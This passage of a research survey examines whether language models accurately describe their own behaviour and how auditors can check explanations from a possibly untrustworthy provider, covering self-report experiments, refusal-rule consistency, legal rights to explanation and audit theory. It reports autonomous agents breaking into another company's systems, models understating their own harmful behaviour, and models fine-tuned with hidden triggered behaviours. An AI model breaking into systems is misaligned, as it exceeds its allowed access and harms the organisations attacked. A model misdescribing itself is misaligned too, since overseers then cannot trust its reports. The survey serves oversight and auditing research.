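3. Work out what the description implies for those cases, and compare.
4. Repeat the comparison with descriptions that other models give of themselves, or with a description of AI models in general.

The conversations have to be separate because a language model reads everything earlier in the same conversation. After deciding twenty applications, it can work out a rule from them as well as any other reader could. If it states a rule first, it may follow that rule until the conversation ends and go back to refusing Ben in the next one.

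The fourth step supplies a baseline, without which a score of 15 out of 16 would look like self-knowledge. Suppose five other lenders use language models that do follow Model A's rule. The description then fits each of those models on all sixteen applicants, but fits the model that gave it on only fifteen, so it could easily come from general knowledge of how lenders behave.

### Macbeth's condo

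Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made general knowledge useless by giving models random preferences. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of decision: Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher total

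Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. If Macbeth gives ceiling height −60 and natural light +40, a condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −34 on those two attributes. One with values of 0.2 and 0.3 scores 0, so he prefers the lower, darker condo.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The training data never stated the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was actually using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. Finally, in fresh conversations, they told the models to imagine making a choice as each character and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

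| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' own weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

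The first row is the baseline. The original models had never seen the choices, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models used. For the third row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The last two rows concern 100 new characters whose choices the models had never learned, so the models relied on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal.

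These reports are far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 for about 55%. People aren't much better. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights.

### What random weights can show

Most home buyers like high ceilings, so when a model reports that it likes them too, its natural behaviour can't show whether the report draws on anything in the model. If the weights a model gives to a home's features are set at random, it is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, and knowing what most buyers like won't help it report its own preference. Testers used planted code words in a similar way to check attribution tools.

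It also separates learning a preference from reporting it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which uses a similar design, measures learning by correlating the model's choices with the preferences that the training data followed, and measures reporting by correlating the same choices with the model's reports. A model that failed to learn Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings should report that it likes them. That report would be faithful even though the training had failed.

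*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. It adds that the design tests stable traits and not the computation behind any single answer. This is not a drawback for a global explanation, which should describe stable traits.

Nobody knows how the models produce these self-descriptions. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models inspect themselves or whether fine-tuning on the choices also gave them a disposition to state the matching weights. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) leans towards self-inspection. It cites an experiment in which models that had learned to take risks called themselves risk-seeking, and a later one that got the same result by adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activations. But a single vector that changes both the choices and the self-description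 would also fit the fine-tuning explanation. An auditor who only compares the report with f can ignore the question unless the report concerns behaviour that nobody has measured.

### Strangers to themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested natural behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves* and included the necessary baselines. They ran nine models from six companies, three of them in two settings, through nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and treating demographic groups differently. Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. They measured these rates, collected predictions of them in various ways, and calculated how well each set of predictions tracked the actual rates.

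| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's actual rates |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
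| Average of other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions made the models' predictions more accurate, but their predictions about themselves were still no better than their predictions about AI agents in general. When asked how often it would give in to a user, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. The average of the other models' rates, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

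Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors, which inflates the result in the fifth row. A cleaner comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. Giving a model its own past results didn't reveal any special insight either. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same results, predicted the model's remaining rates better than the model did (0.28 against 0.19).

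These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is with

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. It came to about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, where models find the same subjects hard, and up to about 97% for breaking company policy as a customer-service agent. The failure of self-report on exam questions is therefore uninformative, but on the policy tasks there was plenty to know, and the models' reports from a description scored 0.01. (Those tasks are long conversations and the test set had only seven conditions, so they make a harsh test.)

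The evaluation closest to a lender's audit covers yes-or-no decisions about things like loans, jobs and parole. The models had to predict how their rate of favourable answers for various demographic groups would differ from their rate for a 40-year-old white man. Models differ a lot in this area too. Self-reports scored −0.11 when the models were given only a description. When the models were shown the exact questions, they scored 0.26, whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

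Models consistently gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, with a gap of 15 percentage points when they worked from descriptions of the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question said "you", compared with 49% when the otherwise identical question asked about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the answers to "would you" as statements of policy and the answers to the general question as estimates of frequency.

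The result isn't entirely negative, because self-predictions made with the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the part of a model's behaviour that the other models' behaviour couldn't predict. Some of that correlation could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Larger models didn't do detectably better. The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

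### Stated rules about refusing

A rate is an unusual thing to ask a model for. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for rules instead. For each of 45 categories of potentially harmful request, the models answered five questions about when they refuse, when they help, and whether the framing of a request makes a difference. A language-model judge then sorted the stated rules into four types:

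- absolute, meaning that the model refuses everything in the category
- conditional, meaning that it names exceptions
- adaptive, meaning that the framing matters as well
- opaque, meaning that the answer is too vague to test

In new conversations, the models responded to requests from three public test sets, which gave 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of responses that match the rule's prediction, counting only requests for which the rule makes one.

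| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Consistency | Harmful requests refused, original wording | Harmful requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

In most mismatches, a model had claimed to refuse every request in a category and then complied with one. Llama and DeepSeek made this claim about more than 70% of the categories. o4-mini followed its stated rules best, but it gave no usable rule for 29% of the categories, sometimes because it refused to describe its policy.

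A high score doesn't show that a model knows its own policy in particular. Mittal's procedure counted refusal as the expected response to plainly harmful requests, whether the rule was absolute, conditional or adaptive. Giving one model another model's rules would therefore rarely turn an expected refusal into an expected answer. Every recorded mismatch came from the test set of plainly harmful requests, so a model scores well mainly by refusing often, as the last two columns suggest.

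The low scores are easier to interpret, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim to refuse everything, with no need for a baseline. But Mittal concedes that asking for precise criteria may push models to state more absolute rules than they otherwise would. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also one of the four models under audit, although the paper calls it external. This probably made little difference, since a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its labels.

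All four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories, or 11%. Models can give different self-descriptions without those descriptions being accurate, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-descriptions are generic. The differences would count as self-knowledge if each model's rules fitted its own behaviour better than the other models' rules did, but the audit doesn't test that.

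### Changing the words or changing the behaviour

If a model's description of its behaviour doesn't match what it does, a developer can train the model to change either the description or the behaviour. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to be consistent across conversations. It uses "self-description" for training that changes what a model says about itself to match what it does, and "self-alignment" for training that changes what it does instead.

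Suppose the lender's model claims to ignore postcodes. Self-description would train it to report that it refuses low-income applicants from postcode Z, while self-alignment would train it to approve Ben. Self-alignment would be better for Ben, but it would seriously hinder an auditor investigating last year's refusals, because the model that made them would no longer exist unless the lender had kept a copy.

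Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. Their method samples a description and a response in separate conversations, scores how well the description predicts the response, and uses the score as a training reward.

Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce realistic sequences of flips for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The training data included the stated probability for only 50 of them. They then used 40 of the other coins to reward the model for stating probabilities that predicted its own flips, and kept the last ten for testing. On those ten, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 means that the stated probabilities match the flips exactly and 0 means that they do no better than one average figure for every coin. A model that had been told the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62, so rewarding the model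 for predicting its own flips worked about as well as giving it the right answers.

In the other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. Training that targeted only these descriptions raised their Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model, from −0.09 to 0.81. These scores aren't comparable with the gains of 11% to 37% for explanations of single answers, which came from different tasks and predictors. Another language model also wrote new requests that Llama would refuse according to its description. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

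Training only the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain in predictability fell to −0.29 because the descriptions stayed as vague as before. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1% to 10%. Training the behaviour and the descriptions together gave a predictability gain of 0.66 and a refusal rate of 3.5% on ordinary requests.

If a model is rewarded when its description and behaviour agree, it can succeed by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues also found that models drifted towards the description "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour if the model decides what counts as safe. To counter this, they demanded specifics, used judges prompted to hold conflicting ethical views, and penalised needless refusals.

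The choice of training cases matters as much. If the cases include only requests that the model always answers, a vague rule earns the same reward as an exact one. A lender would have the same problem if none of its past applicants were like Ben. Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviours for this reason.

### Asking about a hidden behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, study rare behaviours using seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each fine-tuned to do something odd, usually only under a narrow condition, plus one version with no hidden behaviour. One of the seven switches to French when a code word appears. When asked about itself, a model like this tends to reply that it is helpful and harmless.

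Their method compares the model's internal activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts. The average difference gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. They then train a small add-on that keeps the activations close to that direction while the model answers general questions, such as whether its replies are unusual in any way. Another part of the training stops the model from answering in French, the learned behaviour, when it should be describing that behaviour.

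They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers named the behaviour. The new method's average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method that trains one add-on and applies it to any model. The earlier method described a distinctive but wrong behaviour in 59% of its answers, compared with 29% for the new method. An auditor using the new method would still need to discard more than a quarter of its answers, but wouldn't know which ones.

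The reports seem to do more than summarise the fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method to the French-switching model at five points in its training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model had properly learned to switch languages and above 0.50 afterwards, although the data were the same throughout. Another version was trained only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but it also came to give false answers more widely. Its reports mostly described this broader behaviour. Human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the automatic judge had classed as broad, so the method's lead here is less certain than its hit rates are.

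The method's main weakness for a discrimination audit is that it finds the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it. Reports that described the behaviour correctly often included a made-up trigger. For example, the lender's model might report that it rejects people who qualify for a loan, but name a trigger other than the postcode. The method also needs the fine-tuning data and access to the model's internals, so the lender could use it but an auditor with black-box access couldn't.

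### A moving target

A model's descriptions of its behaviour come from the same network as the behaviour itself, so training one can change the other. Pres and colleagues trained only the descriptions and added a term to the training objective to keep the behaviour unchanged, but harmful requests still succeeded somewhat less often.

Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect by fine-tuning four models on records of their own answers to questions about their attitudes and habits. The models had to predict how much more often they affirm a given behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is. All four became better at predicting this gap, but the gap also changed, by 0.27 on average for Llama 3.3 70B and by about 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that has learned its old record may therefore be describing its behaviour before training. The remedy is to measure the behaviour again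 after training and compare the model's new description with that measurement.

Even then, an improvement may not reflect self-knowledge. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after this training. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average behaviour rose by 0.12. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 specific to Gemma. For Llama, the same subtraction leaves only 0.09 of an apparent gain of 0.22. Self-reports about sycophancy and exam accuracy did not consistently improve.

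### Why the results differ

Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54, and Blandfort and Pawar found one of 0.04. The choice of baseline can't explain that gap, because both figures compare a model's reports only with its own behaviour. The baseline does matter for interpreting the figure of 0.24, which would look like weak self-knowledge if answers to questions about AI agents in general hadn't correlated with the model's behaviour as strongly.

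Using instilled behaviour does not simply explain the gap either. Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models' own weights, and got 0.46 and 0.40 before any training in self-report. Those figures are nearly as high as the ones for random weights, but they are much weaker evidence, because the models' own weights presumably follow common sense and another model might have guessed them too. The researchers compared each model only with itself before and after training. Natural behaviour needs a baseline from other models to rule out guessing, which random weights rule out by design.

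The kind of question probably explains more. A model applies its weight on ceiling height every time it chooses between two condos. The rate at which it gives in to users on physics questions can only be counted over many conversations, and may not exist anywhere in the model when someone asks for it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this as a hypothesis, and one of their experiments supports it. They trained Llama to predict features of its next reply to a single prompt, and its accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its reports of general tendencies hardly changed (0.18 to 0.19). On this view, a model could learn to report how much a postcode counts in one decision and still be unable to report how often it turns people down because of it.

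Another difference is that developers teach models to present themselves as honest and harmless, whereas nobody has taught them what to say about Macbeth's preferences in ceilings. Questions about lying or giving harmful help tend to prompt the answers that models were taught. This would fit the many answers of zero in Blandfort and Pawar's study, and the many claims of absolute refusal in Mittal's.

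Models' self-reports tend to be poor on questions like "Do you penalise people from postcode Z?", which ask about a general tendency that nobody deliberately instilled and have one answer much more flattering than the other. A denial from the lender's model is therefore very weak evidence. An admission would be better evidence, since it goes against the usual bias, but the auditor should still change some applicants' postcodes and check whether the model's decisions change. A narrower question, such as how much weight the model gives postcode relative to income when two applicants compete for one loan, is closer to those that models have answered successfully.

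An experiment that combined the two designs could settle much of this. Researchers would ask several models how much weight they give each factor in the same hundred decisions, then check whether each model's report fits its own choices better than the other models' reports do.

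## Auditing explanations from a provider who is not trusted

A language model can misdescribe itself without anyone intending it, but a lender may also have a motive to mislead. An honest account of why Ben was refused a loan would mention his postcode and could lead to a lawsuit. A provider that controls both the model and the tool that explains it, as the lender does, can make the explanations misleading.

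An auditor who uses explanations to learn about a model, for example whether it ever uses the postcode, assumes that the explanations are true of the model. Auditing the explanations means testing that assumption. This has to come first when the provider is not trusted, because false explanations would lead the auditor to wrong conclusions.

### What the law entitles Ben to

If Ben lives in the European Union and no person took part in the lender's decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles him to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her it had weighted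 certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit.

The Court held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Ben's lender might therefore write that he would have got the loan with a high income. But the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, so a letter that left out his postcode would probably break the law.

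Ben couldn't tell that anything was missing, though. The Austrian court that referred CK's case saw this problem, and argued that the right would be useless if people couldn't verify the information, since any company could send them something incorrect. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify all this.

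It asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can establish that it is accurate. The Court of Justice answered this together with other questions, and required an explanation of what the company actually did. A false explanation is therefore unlawful, but the recipient doesn't get the means to expose one. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So officials may be able to check an explanation when Ben can't. Under the judgment, they must balance the interests involved, but it sets no test of whether the explanation matches the model.

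*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessments of creditworthiness. The article contains nothing about checking the explanation.

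In December 2026, this right has no practical effect. The Act has applied in general since 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation given while the postponement was still a proposal, explained that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86. After that date, the Act will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that starts using Model B before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to explain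 it under Article 86.

The GDPR right applies now, but the Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the national governments' position on 21 October. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as proposals on 17 November. It also notes that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, which shows how people might pool the information they receive.

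### If the explanations are true

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) ask in *XAudit* how much explanations help an auditor when the provider is truthful. The provider keeps the model secret but returns an output and an explanation for every input the auditor submits. The auditor knows what kind of model it is and wants to find out whether one feature, such as the postcode, ever changes the output.

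Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a share ε of all pairs get different outputs, the auditor needs about (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) pairs to find such a pair with probability 1 − δ. Explanations can greatly reduce this work, but in the worst case they hardly help.

| Explanation | Kind of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
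| Nearest counterfactual | Linear classifier | 1 |
| Anchor | Linear classifier with d features | Roughly proportional to d · log(1/ε) |
| Decision path | Tree with V nodes | Proportional to V |

One counterfactual is enough because the shortest path to a linear classifier's boundary meets it at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. Suppose a lender adds up 3 × income, 2 × savings and 0 × distance from the city centre, in suitable units, and approves anyone with a total of at least 13. For an applicant with zero on every feature, the nearest approved case has an income of 3, savings of 2 and the same distance. The auditor can infer from these changes that income and savings are weighted 3 to 2 and that distance has no effect.

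This works only if the counterfactual can change every feature by any amount. Ben's features are yes-or-no, so a truthful lender could still return only his counterfactual about income.

An anchor for a linear classifier can be true and still give an auditor no information beyond the classifier's output. This happens when the anchor covers only inputs that lie in the same direction as the original, because the classifiers in this part of the study always treat such inputs alike. In the worst case, auditing with anchors therefore takes a number of queries comparable to learning the model without explanations. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, though, typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries.

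For a tree, the explanation is the series of tests that led to the output, and the auditor changes features on that path to reach new branches. In Model B's four-line rule list, for example, the path for an applicant with a blemished record, a high income and an unstable job contains only the test of the record. Correcting the record reveals the test of income, lowering the income reveals the test of the job, and making the job stable reveals the test of the postcode, for a total of four queries. Yadav and colleagues stop as soon as the audited feature appears on a path, but a tree can test the postcode and then give the same output either way, so an auditor should confirm the finding with two applicants who differ only in postcode.

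### If the explanations may be false

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't assume that the explainer is truthful, and they give the auditor less power by not letting it choose inputs. The auditor might be a consumer group that collects letters from n random applicants. It sees each applicant's features, the decision and the explanation. Each explanation is again a region with a simple classifier, and its local loss is the share of the region where that classifier disagrees with the model.

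The auditor chooses a threshold γ for the local loss and tries to estimate the share of explanations that reach or exceed it. This share is called the explainability loss:

L_γ = P( local loss of the explanation for x ≥ γ )

Averaging the local losses would be simpler but would hide an important difference. The average is 0.1 both when one explanation in ten is completely wrong and the others are perfect, and when every explanation is wrong on a tenth of its region.

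Suppose Model B's lender tells Ben that it refuses everyone with a low income, and tells the other fifteen applicants that it follows Model A's rule. Ben's explanation has a local loss of 1/8, and the explanation given to the others has a local loss of 1/16.

| Threshold γ | Explanations that fail | Explainability loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All sixteen | 1 |
| 0.10 | Ben's | 1/16 |
| 0.15 | None | 0 |

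To check one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in its region. If 1,000 people send in their letters and the region covers a quarter of all applicants, about 250 of them can help test the explanation. If the region covers one applicant in a million, probably none of them can. The locality λ therefore limits the audit. It is the smallest share of the data that any of the explainer's regions covers.

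Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound on the number of applicants. Let ε₁ be the error allowed in the threshold, ε₂ the error allowed in the estimate, and ε the larger of the two. For every auditor, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if n is no more than

c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number grows roughly as 1/λ. The result holds even for explanations as simple as a box-shaped region with one constant output.

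The difficult part of the proof was showing that an auditor with too few applicants to judge any single region can't succeed by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore constructed models for which seeing fewer than some number of applicants in a region, on the order of 1/ε, gives no information about which model is being audited.

They also prove an upper bound. The auditor splits the applicants into two groups, takes explanations from one group and tests them on the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this succeeds with high probability if n is about

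1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

This number also grows as 1/λ, so an audit is feasible if the regions are reasonably large and the auditor doesn't need a very precise answer.

### Three spheres

An explanation sometimes has to cover a tiny region to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three spheres that have the same centre and slightly different radii. A point is equally likely to come from each sphere. The model outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. The explainer has to use a ball-shaped region and a linear classifier, as gradient-based tools implicitly do.

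They prove that for any point on the outer sphere, the explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, which can't follow the curve of the spheres across a large region. The spheres are nearly flat within a small enough region, but the share of a sphere that fits in such a region shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added.

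| Dimensions | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Data points needed to expect 100 in that region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/9 | 900 |
| 5 | 1/81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1/19,683 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 1/1,162,261,467 | about 116 billion |

With 20 dimensions, the share is 3^(−19), or about one part in 1.16 billion. The auditor would need more than ten times as many points as there are people alive today.

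Yet the model is very simple, and one sentence explains it globally: it outputs −1 for a point on the middle sphere and +1 otherwise. That explanation covers all the data, so a few hundred random points would test it well. An auditor can therefore sometimes check a global explanation easily even when accurate local ones are impossible to check, at least if the local ones have to be linear.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect local explanations of images to have the same problem. People usually judge a heat-map by whether it looks sensible for the image it explains, and the linear classifier it implies would work on almost no other natural image. Even Anchors, which normally looks for rules with wide coverage, explains images using unrealistic composites, so its regions contain almost no real images.

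### Why small tables are easier

A rule such as "refuse anyone with a credit score of 649 or less" can cover a large share of a lender's applicants. If every region covers at least 1% of them, 10,000 applicants are enough to expect at least 100 in each. Anchors can therefore be auditable on tables with few columns. (The lower bound doesn't even apply to the lender's four yes-or-no features, because it assumes that every data point has some feature whose exact value practically never recurs.)

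However, a provider could use few columns and still issue an explanation that covers only a small region, such as one exact income. A regulator could address this by requiring each explanation to cover a minimum share of applicants. But some decisions may have no accurate explanation that is both simple and broad enough to meet this requirement.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. For example, every region in the letters about Model B covers at least half of all applicants, so the audit is easy. With a threshold of 0.15, the lender passes with a perfect score even though none of the sixteen letters mentions the postcode. A stricter threshold would catch this lender, but if people like Ben made up only one applicant in a thousand, Model A's rule would have a local loss of 0.001 and pass almost any threshold.

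### What more access changes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users who see only a model's decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the model deserves trust. They call for an auditor with more access, but do not specify what kind of access.

Being able to choose inputs freely already helps the auditor a great deal. By a standard formula for estimating a proportion, ln(2/δ) / (2t²) random inputs from a region are enough to estimate its local loss to within t with probability 1 − δ. For five percentage points and 95% confidence, about 740 inputs are enough, however little of the data the region covers. The auditor also needs a clear statement of the region, which LIME doesn't provide, and a way to produce realistic inputs from it. The answers must come from the model the lender uses on real applicants.

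Access to the weights would help with the last condition, because the auditor could run the model privately and the lender couldn't treat test cases differently. Someone would still have to confirm that these are the weights in use. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need this "white-box" access, which also lets them study the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, code and documentation. In Ben's case, those records could show where the postcode rule came from, which querying the model cannot reveal.

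In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from extra access. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model it could access. Access ranged from the outputs alone, to the raw scores behind them, to the activity of the hidden layers.

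Access barely improved estimates of how differently a classifier treats two groups. It reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. The researchers point out that the difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

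Access to the model mattered much more when the auditor had to detect whether a reported response belonged to the submitted input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only yes-or-no outputs scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries they had. Raw scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05.

A third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. On the same scale, auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 scored with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. But these auditors had learned from one type of lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on that type to 0.67 on others.

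None of these tasks involved auditing explanations, and the study didn't vary access to weights or training data. Its results still suggest that an auditor should mainly need more queries if the outputs are genuine, because local loss is also an average over outputs. Access to the internals becomes more important if the provider might falsify the outputs too. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

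Real auditors may get much less access. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only outside investigation. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

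For some systems, Regulation 2026/1744 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to appoint independent auditors and to order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the systems the Office oversees: those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally oversee a lender's own scoring model.

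### Tracing one answer through a large network

An auditor who has a large network's weights still can't read them like a written rule. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic introduced one way to use the weights. They train a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as many separate patterns, which are usually easier to interpret. They then graph how these patterns influenced one another and the output for one prompt.

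*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". According to the graph, it first activated patterns for Texas, then combined them with patterns for naming a capital. The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas patterns with patterns for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

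Like changing Ben's postcode, this tests a local explanation by intervention, but the change takes place inside the network. Unlike a comparison of inputs and outputs, it can support a claim about how the model reached its answer. However, it confirms only the steps that the researchers altered, on the prompts they tried.

Tracing can also contradict a model's reports about itself. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one.

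Each graph covers a single prompt, and a global account is difficult for several reasons. The second network only approximates the original model, and in one test it predicted the same next token about half the time. To match the model exactly on a given prompt, the researchers add corrections for that prompt and hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. They can also calculate connections between patterns without using any particular prompt, but many of these are misleading because they link patterns that are never active together.

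Tracing often fails even as a local method. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An auditor who traced ten refusals would also face the sampling problem, since the ten might not include a case like Ben's.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to put information about their internals into words, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing interpretability methods to produce target answers to three kinds of question:

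- What does a particular internal pattern represent?
- How would the output change if someone altered a particular part of the internal activity?
- How much did particular words in the input influence the output?

After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than another model learned to explain them, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This makes it less likely that the explanations reflect only general knowledge of how language models work.

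An answer to the first question applies wherever the pattern occurs, so it is a small part of a global explanation. Answers to the other two questions concern single prompts. All three kinds of answer depend on the methods that supplied the target answers, and a model trained on those targets can learn the mistakes in them.

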